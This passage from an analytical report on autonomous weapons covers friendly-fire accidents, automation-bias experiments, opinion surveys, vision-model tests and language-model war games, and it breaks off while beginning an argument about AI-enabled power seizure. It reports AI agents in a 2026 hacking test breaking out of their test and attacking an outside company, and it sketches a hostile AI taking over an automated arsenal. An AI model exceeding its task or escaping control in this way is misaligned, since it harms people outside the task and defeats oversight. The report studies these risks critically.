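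- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, of which the cockpit gave no warning.

- The battery could check encrypted IFF codes but had not loaded the simpler codes that all coalition aircraft also used.

- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew lacked the wider picture of friendly aircraft, not that the computer was in charge.

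- The planners who set the return route had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who investigated the human side of the shootdowns, puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures might start from different moments. The difference matters because a crew with a minute could radio another unit, while one with ten seconds could do little more than accept or reject the computer's classification. The board's figure is probably the better one, because it had access to flight data and witnesses from both countries. But the crew had been trained to engage early and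 trust the system, so they might have fired early however much time they had.

### Patriot and the F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders let Patriot batteries stay in automatic mode only if their launchers were on standby, so that a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April.

Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to detect, the interceptor's own radar seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the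 aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

People had opened the interlock without anyone deciding to fire. The standby rule relied on the officer remembering which mode the batteries were in when he believed a missile was coming. It would have been safer if returning a launcher to ready had also switched the battery out of automatic mode, although this would have slowed the response to a real ballistic missile.

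The Army's board of inquiry wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crew did what the Army had taught them and probably didn't know that an F/A-18 was there. His argument about blame is convincing. The board was right that there was one more check, since operators can abort a Patriot missile after launch, but this is of little use if they still believe the target is real.

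### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns. It found that encrypted IFF had performed very badly. IFF had done just as badly in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The panel also found that air-defence systems did not reliably share information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in which it was used.

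According to the panel's figures, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to one per 20,500 sorties, but they were 18% of engagements, because US Patriot units fired at only 11 supposed threats during the war. The small error rate matters so much because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Under those conditions, even a very accurate classifier will produce a good share of false alarms, and a crew that trusts every alarm will act on them.

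Hawley's explanation goes back to 1991. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles that year, the Army cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. Crews practised set drills, and continued to train this way even after tests showed Patriot misclassifying aircraft. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

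Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's team to investigate, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at staying alert for days when nothing happens and then grasping a complicated situation almost at once. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. If so, a weapon can operate without effective human supervision even though its manual puts a human on the loop.

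Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some interest in showing that he was right. Still, the Defense Science Board's task force reached similar conclusions in June 2004, four months before his team first briefed General Vane. Hawley does not oppose automatic fire altogether. He thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who insisted on checking everything. Patriot had the opposite failure in 1991, when a software error prevented a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 Americans, according to a US government report quoted by The Register (2004).

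### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi drones and missiles had been attacking the ships that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation. The first jet's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second crew accelerated away, and the other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

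The captain decided to shoot, as on Vincennes, and the equipment that should have identified the aircraft was failing, as with the Tornado. IFF had broken down repeatedly, the data link that shares aircraft positions had been out for about three hours that evening, and the sailors on watch wrongly believed both were working. They also thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

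An override switch can't help if a warning doesn't reach the person who could use it. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The War Zone reports that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

The investigators judged that the captain's decision was wrong given the information he had, and the Navy relieved him of command about a month after the incident. It also spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that affected ships across the fleet. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only training, teamwork and cohesion, so someone who read nothing else would conclude that only the people had failed.

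On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, and New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* linked the losses to the Patriot and Gettysburg cases. But according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, later reports, which Central Command has not confirmed, blamed a Kuwaiti fighter with a pilot aboard. If those reports are right, the case has little to do with automatic weapons.

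| Case | Main cause | Human role | What ended the firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohatla, 2007 | Mechanical fault, according to the board of inquiry | An officer tried to stop the gun and failed | The gun ran out of ammunition, according to press reports |
| El Paso, 1989 | Phalanx re-engaged a falling drone | Crew had begun a live-fire exercise | The burst ended |
| Jarrett, 1991 | Phalanx apparently mistook chaff for a missile | Crew had set automatic mode | The burst ended |
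| Yūgiri, 1996 | Phalanx hit the towing aircraft | Officer gave the order to fire too early | The aircraft went down |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crew misread correct data | Captain ordered the launch | Two missiles destroyed the airliner |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Broad criteria and no IFF reply | Crew accepted the classification and fired | The missile hit |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | False track, with launchers back at ready in automatic mode | Officer did not intend to fire | The missile hit |
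| Gettysburg, 2024 | Failed identification and poor coordination | Captain ordered the launch | Two missiles fired; the crew held fire on a third jet |

### Whether such accidents are avoidable

Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and one step follows another so quickly that people have no time to work out what is happening. Designers can correct each known fault, but they can't foresee all the ways the parts can interact, and every new safety device adds more.

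The F/A-18 is the best example of this among these cases. The standby rule was a sensible response to the Tornado accident, but its combination with automatic mode, a false track and an ambiguous order led to the launch of a missile that no one wanted to fire. The argument is weaker for the Tornado, because a working IFF set would have prevented that accident and narrower criteria might well have done so too. Neither measure required deep insight into complex systems. At Lohatla, a solid stop might have been enough to prevent the accident.

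Some organisations run complex, fast and dangerous systems for years with few accidents, and defenders of automated weapons can cite them in reply. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who call these high-reliability organisations, give aircraft carrier decks, nuclear submarines and air traffic control as examples. Their staff keep trying to catch small errors before they grow. Hawley accepts that such reliability is possible but thinks Patriot units have not achieved it, partly because the Army moves operators to other jobs before they become expert.

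Some evidence suggests that procedures helped. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire without its permission, and they hit no more friendly aircraft in that war. But they fired at nothing else either, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at them, so the new rule was never really tested. The Army later taught crews to question the computer and gave them practice with cases like those of 2003. But in a 2006 trial of new software, Hawley's team still saw simulated friendly-fire shootdowns far too often, and in 2017 he wrote that such shootdowns still occurred in tests.

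The Gettysburg shootdown is also some evidence against the view that armed forces learn from these accidents, because failures of identification and of the shared picture of the air contributed to it nearly twenty years after the Defense Science Board called for improvements in both. But the Navy and the Army are different organisations, and one case doesn't establish a trend. On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of Perrow's argument, in which interlocks and training can prevent particular accidents, but a force that operates such weapons for decades should expect others.

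### Failures without a count of successes

None of this gives a rate at which automatic weapons hit the wrong target. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many hours each weapon spent in automatic mode, how many objects it examined and how often it correctly held fire. The Patriot figures from 2003 come closest, but they cover one system in one short war. No reliable count of the same kind exists for Phalanx or for the guns at Lohatla.

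The record is also selective. When a supervisor stops a mistaken shot, there is no wreckage and often no inquiry. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of such near misses with Patriot in 1991. So although nobody in these eight cases stopped a mistaken shot once it was under way, they don't show that human supervision is useless. Inquiries are also more likely when the victims are friendly troops or a planeload of civilians than when they are a few local people in a war zone, so mistakes that killed local people may be missing from the record.

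These cases apply only partly to an uncrewed warship or howitzer. An uncrewed gun would have no crew aboard to be hurt in an accident like Lohatla, but it could still hit other people within range, and nobody aboard could cut the power by hand. Remote supervisors would depend on data links like those that failed on Gettysburg. Because the weapons in these cases followed written rules, the accidents provide almost no evidence about AI that exceeds its instructions. The British board could compare the Tornado's flight path with Patriot's criteria and conclude that the criteria were too broad. If a weapon had learned to recognise targets from examples, investigators might have no written criterion to check.

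## Experiments and surveys: how people supervise weapons and what the public accepts

Accident records seldom include the mistaken shots that a supervisor stopped. An experiment can count those too, because the experimenter decides when the machine is wrong and records whether the participant goes along with it. The drawback is that participants are in no danger, and most have never operated a weapon.

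### When the machine gives bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output despite good evidence that it is reliable.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, worked with Boussemart and colleagues on *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. They set out to test whether people planning missile strikes rely more on automation when they are short of time, because it helps them cope with the extra work. If so, people will check its output least carefully in the fast engagements where a mistake is hardest to reverse.

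In an earlier test, researchers designing the control screen for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight, tried out a rough version of a decision aid. They found that more automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance, and they saw a potential for automation bias. Two other laboratory experiments, on a general supervisory task, found that automated aids improved performance and reduced workload. People had trouble returning to manual control after using the most automated aid, but complacency and automation bias appeared at every level of automation. Limiting a weapon's software to recommendations, as in Phalanx's manual mode, may therefore not be enough to make its operator check them.

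*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right.

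Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence in the technology among people who know a little about it. The fall is less certain than the rise because about three-quarters of respondents scored in the bottom third of the knowledge and experience scale. All these figures include changes that corrected an error.

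### The West Point experiment

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

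The cadets switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on an AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the young public did so in 9.0%. But the advice was wrong in only about half of the rounds in which it was given. When it was wrong, a statistical model estimates that 8.3% of cadets' answers (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%) and 18.2% of the public's (15.0 to 21.3%) switched from correct to wrong. The cadets did not catch the error in all the other rounds with wrong advice, because in some they had already made the same mistake themselves.

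Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but their data do not establish this because the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took part about three years later than the public, after AI chatbots had become widespread. They were all students at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They also got 77% of practice answers right, against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two options. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, but neither predicted who would make the error. That counts somewhat against AI education as the cause.

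The cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the experimenters chose right and wrong advice at random whatever the label, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. It was sensible for the cadets to trust the label, even though it was worthless as a guide to accuracy. A crew could likewise trust a new weapon because of a reassuring but worthless test report.

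The paper also reports algorithm aversion in 44% of rounds for cadets and 45% for the public, but in most of these rounds people may have agreed with the advice rather than rejected it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, and the paper analyses 516. It must therefore have counted nearly all of them, including rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

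They also cite USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, arguing that the crew rejected a correct output from Aegis. The Navy's inquiry only partly supports this, since it found that sailors had misread the system's data under stress.

### The errors that these experiments miss

The West Point experiment tested only errors of commission, so it is more relevant to a human in the loop than to a human on the loop, whose typical failure is to do nothing. To measure that failure, an experiment would need to have people watch a mostly reliable system for hours before it selected a wrong target without an alarm.

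According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People in the aircraft task, whose aid was wrong half the time, may therefore have seemed more vigilant than they would be with an accurate weapon system.

A better machine can still make attacks safer overall, even if its operator becomes complacent. In an invented example, a system misidentifies 10 targets in 100 and its operator catches nine of the mistakes, so one gets through. A better system misidentifies only one target in 100, and a complacent operator catches half of those mistakes, so one gets through in every 200 targets, half the earlier rate. The danger comes when something, such as a new kind of decoy, makes the better system fail often and its operator has got out of the habit of checking.

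*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the causes of automation bias into users, technical design and organisations. It recommends setting standards for how well users must understand a system before using it. Experiments with individuals at a screen are mostly about users. In a military unit, standing orders may require an operator to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, and the operator can then follow bad advice without being biased. The Patriot crews of 2003, who were trained to trust the system, were partly in this position. Kahn is an author of both experiments and the CSET study, so other researchers still need to repeat this work.

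### How long a supervisor has

The time before a missile arrives is its distance divided by its speed. If a ship detects a missile at 20 km, it has

20,000 m ÷ 300 m/s = 67 seconds

against a missile just below the speed of sound, and

20,000 m ÷ 900 m/s = 22 seconds

against a fast supersonic one. The supervisor cannot use all of this time. Phalanx opens fire at about 3.6 km, so the decision has to come while the missile covers the first 16.4 km, which takes 55 seconds in the slow case and 18 in the fast one.

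Participants in the aircraft task had 7 or 10 seconds just to look at one picture. They considered the advice after that, with no other aircraft to watch and nobody talking to them. In combat, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute at most. Some Israeli officers reported spending about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

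These are the times people were allowed or chose to spend, so they do not show how long a competent person needs to reach a correct decision. The calculation is therefore more reliable for ruling out supervision than for showing that it is adequate. In 18 seconds an operator can accept or veto what the computer proposes, but can hardly investigate it. In 55 seconds an operator who was already watching might check the track against a list of friendly flights or call another ship, if the communications worked.

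Detecting a missile earlier helps more than deciding faster. If an aircraft or another ship reports the missile at 60 km, the time to impact rises to 200 seconds at a speed of 300 m/s, or 67 seconds at about 900 m/s. The argument that people react too slowly applies mainly to missile defence. Operators firing a howitzer at a parked vehicle or sending a drone boat towards a moored ship seldom have to act within 20 seconds, so lack of time is a much weaker reason for leaving a person out of those attacks.

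### How many platforms one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use a simple formula to estimate how many robots one operator can handle:

number of robots = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it before moving on. If a drone boat can patrol alone for 120 seconds and each interaction takes 30 seconds, the formula gives 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5 boats per operator. While the first boat patrols alone, the operator has time to deal with four others before returning to it.

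Five is an upper bound, because the formula assumes that the boats need attention one after another, at convenient intervals. It also leaves out the time needed to recall what each boat was doing. If that adds 10 seconds to every interaction, the bound falls to four.

The first assumption fails for firing decisions, because one attack can threaten every boat at once. If all five boats request permission to fire in the same second, the operator answers the first after 30 seconds and the last after 150. If missiles are detected at 20 km, the operator could finish two decisions before impact when they fly at 300 metres a second, but none when they fly at 900. A boat waiting for permission to fire has a neglect time of zero, so the formula gives one boat per operator.

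Researchers who had one person manage four highly autonomous unmanned vehicles worried that vehicles would miss their assigned times on target while waiting for the operator's attention. Software that helps with decisions can shorten these waits, but it may also leave the operator less aware of what is happening and more inclined to accept whatever the software proposes.

Another weakness of the formula as a guide to staffing is that it gives a higher number of boats per operator when the operator rushes. If the operator spends 10 seconds on each boat instead of 30, the number rises from five to 13, although the boats are no better. A navy that advertises a high ratio of boats to operators may have better boats, or its operators may be giving each decision less thought.

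Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using target-selection software called Maven, needed twenty people to perform about as well as a targeting cell that had more than two thousand staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison covers speed and output but does not show whether each target received as much scrutiny.

### What the public accepts

Surveys measure what people would permit such weapons to do. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 internet users in nine countries in early 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a "defense system" that automatically detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated their agreement with statements about autonomous weapons. The table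 gives mean scores for three of the uses and one of the statements.

| Country | AI analyses satellite images | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | "Machines should never decide life and death without human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
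| US | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Autonomous destruction was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its mean rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain. People in the other eight countries tended to find it acceptable, yet they also agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

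The wording may explain part of this contradiction. "Defense system" sounds protective, and "enemy units" could mean drones or empty vehicles as well as soldiers. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people's moral objections would have mattered more if the question had described an offensive weapon. Missing answers may explain another part. In France, 904 of 1,000 respondents rated the statement about life and death, but only 674 rated the autonomous weapon. People with stronger objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to answer none of the six questions about military uses, so the averages may somewhat overstate support.

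The best predictor of support for military AI was whether respondents thought AI in general was good for society, followed by how readily they accepted military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined. It did predict opposition to the autonomous weapon, though much less strongly than a favourable view of AI predicted support. Many people seem to judge these weapons partly by their opinion of AI in everyday life, and that opinion could change quickly for reasons unconnected with war.

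Public support also depends on context. In two survey experiments that Horowitz published in 2016, Americans were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups might do so, and more willing to use them to protect American troops. Later research cited by Jungherr and colleagues found that some opponents object on principle, while others would change their minds if the weapons worked well.

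### What soldiers think

There is less evidence about serving officers. Kahn and colleagues report that in earlier surveys, American military samples trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how armed forces should use and oversee it. The cadets they surveyed themselves, most of whom will soon be officers, were similar. They were more excited about AI than the young public, but more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points. Among the young public, more agreed than disagreed, by 27 points.

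These attitudes are encouraging for anyone who relies on human supervision, but they predict behavior poorly. Cadets who expressed doubts about AI in a questionnaire still followed some of its wrong answers. Sergeants and mid-career officers, who would supervise many of these weapons, might also answer differently.

### Opinion data and the "public conscience"

Opinion surveys matter to the legal debate because of the Martens clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899. It provides that where no treaty covers a case, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that widespread public revulsion shows these weapons violate the clause.

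The nine-country survey gives this argument limited support. It is good evidence that people in very different political systems, including China and the United States, want human control over decisions to kill. An advocate can reasonably claim that this general principle reflects conscience better than people's ratings of a particular weapon, because those ratings mix moral judgments with guesses about usefulness.

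But most of the survey's ratings suggest that the public does not reject every weapon that fires by itself. The survey did not ask people to distinguish a gun that shoots down missiles from one that finds and shoots soldiers, the distinction a treaty would probably need. It also left out Africa, Latin America, Ukraine and Russia, so its results cannot be taken to represent world opinion.

Even a perfect worldwide poll would not settle whether international law already prohibits these weapons. States make treaties, and customary law comes from what states do and accept as binding. Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause can prohibit a weapon on its own, and "conscience" in the clause may mean a considered moral judgement rather than a majority's first answer to an online questionnaire. Opinion data can give governments a reason to negotiate a rule, but they are less useful as proof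 that one already exists.

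## Simulations and security tests: AI errors, intruders and systems that exceed their orders

A supervisor's lapses matter less if the software rarely makes mistakes. Unlike the rule-based weapons in the accident record, newer targeting programs learn from examples, so researchers have to test how they respond to unfamiliar pictures or orders. The tests described here used photographs, invented crises and computer networks rather than loaded guns, and it is often debatable how far the results apply to such weapons.

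### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

A program that has learned from clear photographs may fail when rain or branches hide part of a vehicle. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO measured this effect in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, using pictures of 18 types of military vehicle. One program they tested, which had learned from general internet images with no special training on these vehicles, identified 81% of them correctly in clear pictures. When the researchers covered about 80% of each picture with upright grey bars, its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points. When they covered the same share with thin grey streaks imitating rain, accuracy fell by 60 points, to about one in five.

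Extra training improved accuracy much more on clear pictures than in simulated snow. The team trained the last stage of another program on 16 pictures of each vehicle, and its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 56% to 88%. Its robustness score for snow, which is average accuracy over all levels of covering divided by accuracy on clear pictures, fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before training and 32% after. An army that tested the program only in good weather would therefore overestimate the benefit of the training. Size helped more in snow, where the largest program averaged about 63%.

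Grey streaks only roughly imitate weather, but real footage has produced a similar drop in accuracy. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used 289 images of vehicles, cut from three public videos from Ukraine, to test the program that had earlier scored 81%. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, so testing it only on the first and third would have hidden how often it failed on the second. It only had to name the type of vehicle, such as a truck or a self-propelled gun, and the researchers had already picked out each vehicle for it.

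A weapon also has to find the vehicle. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detection programs on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles, filmed at military sites in France and Norway. None had been trained on military images. The best overall score was 29% average precision. On a stricter version of the measure, no program reached 10% for small objects seen from the air.

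Average precision, the measure used for these scores, combines missed objects with false detections across all the confidence levels at which a program might report something, so the scores do not mean that the best program missed 71% of its targets. A detection also counts only if the box that the program draws overlaps closely enough with the correct one. Some detections failed because the program found a tank but left its gun barrel outside the box. The scores are better evidence that civilian training data are not enough than of how often a finished weapon would go wrong. When the team retrained one detector on drone pictures of Chinese cities, its score rose from 17.5% to 27.1% for aerial views but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% for ground views.

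The test also put tanks and family cars into a single class, "vehicle". Even a perfect score would not have shown that a program could tell a military target from a civilian one, let alone a fighting soldier from one who was surrendering.

Programs can keep working in new conditions. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a program that classifies civilian road vehicles. On 311 images from a different source than its original data, it kept a score of at least 0.90 out of 1 on three of its four main classes. On the fourth, minivans, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.72, mostly because the program declined to answer 25% of the time, up from 2.4%; it seldom gave a wrong answer.

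A targeting program that gives no output when its confidence is low would be much safer than one that always gives an answer, provided that the gun holds fire when there is no output. This rule would suit a howitzer or a drone boat on patrol, but it would be less suitable for a gun that defends a ship against missiles, because holding fire when in doubt could let a missile sink the ship.

Errors of this kind also tend to repeat, because every copy of a program has the same weaknesses, whereas human gunners make different mistakes. An autoloader lets each copy make the same error repeatedly. Alblas and colleagues tried to find such weaknesses by having a second AI system sort test images into groups and describe what each group had in common. This worked for distortions they had added to photographs of dogs. With military vehicles, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the team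 concluded that people could not yet leave the checking to the software.

### Language models in war games

Recognition software labels what a camera sees, but large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could advise on what to attack and how far to escalate. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play the leaders of eight invented nations in a series of crises. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a US–China war game and found the models could be more aggressive. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

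*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), the newer study that deals most directly with targeting, reports 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, a single model played six nations for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per nation per turn from a list of 30. Llama ordered at least one strike on a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in about two-thirds of its simulations. GPT-4o did so in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. The models' strikes also tended to endanger more civilians towards the end of a simulation.

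According to the study, half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. Five of the 30 were strikes on civilian targets. A player choosing three actions at random each time would have ordered about 42 of these per simulation. Llama, the worst of the models, averaged 3.5. The models evidently avoided civilian targets most of the time, but a model that rarely proposes such strikes is still dangerous if the person who approves its proposals has stopped reading them carefully.

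In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. None of them chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model chose this deliberately in only one. In the other two, a rule that simulated accidents escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 to the maximum.

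In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It would have looked cautious if tested only without deadlines. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot attribute the whole difference to time pressure.

The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight models about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them on escalation. It varied the countries and wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but every model used them in less than 2%.

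These figures differ from Payne's partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while he counted whole games. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, a game of about 16 turns, the average in Payne's tournament, would include nuclear use a little over a quarter of the time. Payne also used different models, which faced an opponent and could lose. No single rate therefore shows how often "AI" in general would use nuclear weapons.

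The finding about consistency is less dramatic but more useful for weapons. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times in the same words, changing only the order of the possible answers. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of escalation questions. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The team used a setting that allows some random variation, which an army could reduce. Still, a buyer who ran an acceptance test once would learn little about what the model would recommend next time.

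A fair objection is that a model playing a game is not a deployed weapon. The models chose from written menus, no one could be hurt, and researchers rather than a military wrote their instructions. The software that points a gun at a vehicle does not reason about escalation. Jensen and colleagues accept much of this and say their format does not approximate real use. The objection is a convincing reason not to treat these results as a forecast of what an uncrewed howitzer would do. It is weaker when the concern is planning software, because armed forces are already using language models in their analysis, and a model that proposes targets in text for an officer to approve does a job similar to the one in the game.

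### Intruders

An intruder who took control of an armed platform could misuse it even if its software worked correctly. The best public evidence on how well weapons resist intrusion comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) described the Pentagon as "just beginning to grapple" with the scale of the problem. Testers routinely found weaknesses that could affect a weapon's mission in most systems under development between 2012 and 2017, according to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018), though officials often believed those systems were secure.

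The Intercept (2018) reported that the auditors thought the known weaknesses were probably a fraction of the total because testing was limited. This makes progress hard to measure, since a programme that tests more will find more weaknesses even if its weapons are getting safer.

In its next report on the subject, GAO (2021) found that the Pentagon was doing more testing. But some of the weapon contracts it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when awarded, and officials added only vague ones later. A contractor has to meet only the terms of the contract, so a navy that wants a secure launcher has to specify one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) leads with the complaint that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. Managers under pressure to speed up programmes may be tempted to save time on security testing.

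None of this is a case of an intruder firing someone else's gun. A weakness might let an outsider read data or shut a system down without giving control of the trigger, and the audits covered all kinds of weapons, most of them crewed. They are relevant to uncrewed platforms mainly because these have fewer defences once an intruder is inside. A tank crew that saw its turret moving by itself could cut the power. On a drone boat, the remaining defence might be a firing interlock in a circuit that software cannot close, and hardly any published design documents mention one.

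### AI agents outside their assigned task

Until recently, the idea that an AI system might knowingly exceed its instructions rested mostly on theory and small experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had no weapons, and their tasks rewarded breaking into systems. A program that only sorts camera images into "tank" and "truck" cannot form such a plan. The case is more relevant to software that would plan a mission for a group of armed boats, and it suggests that such software may exceed the limits of its task. If the boats must not fire outside a certain area, it would be safer to enforce that limit with a separate device that the planning software cannot change.

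### The argument about coups and takeovers

Everything so far concerns mistakes and break-ins that might kill people in a single engagement. Some researchers worry about something larger, that automated arsenals could remove the need for soldiers to agree. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025) made the best-known version of this argument in a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. A hostile AI system could take the place of the small group. Applied to weapons, the argument has four premises:

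1. Taking or keeping power by force usually requires the cooperation of many armed people, and some of them may refuse.

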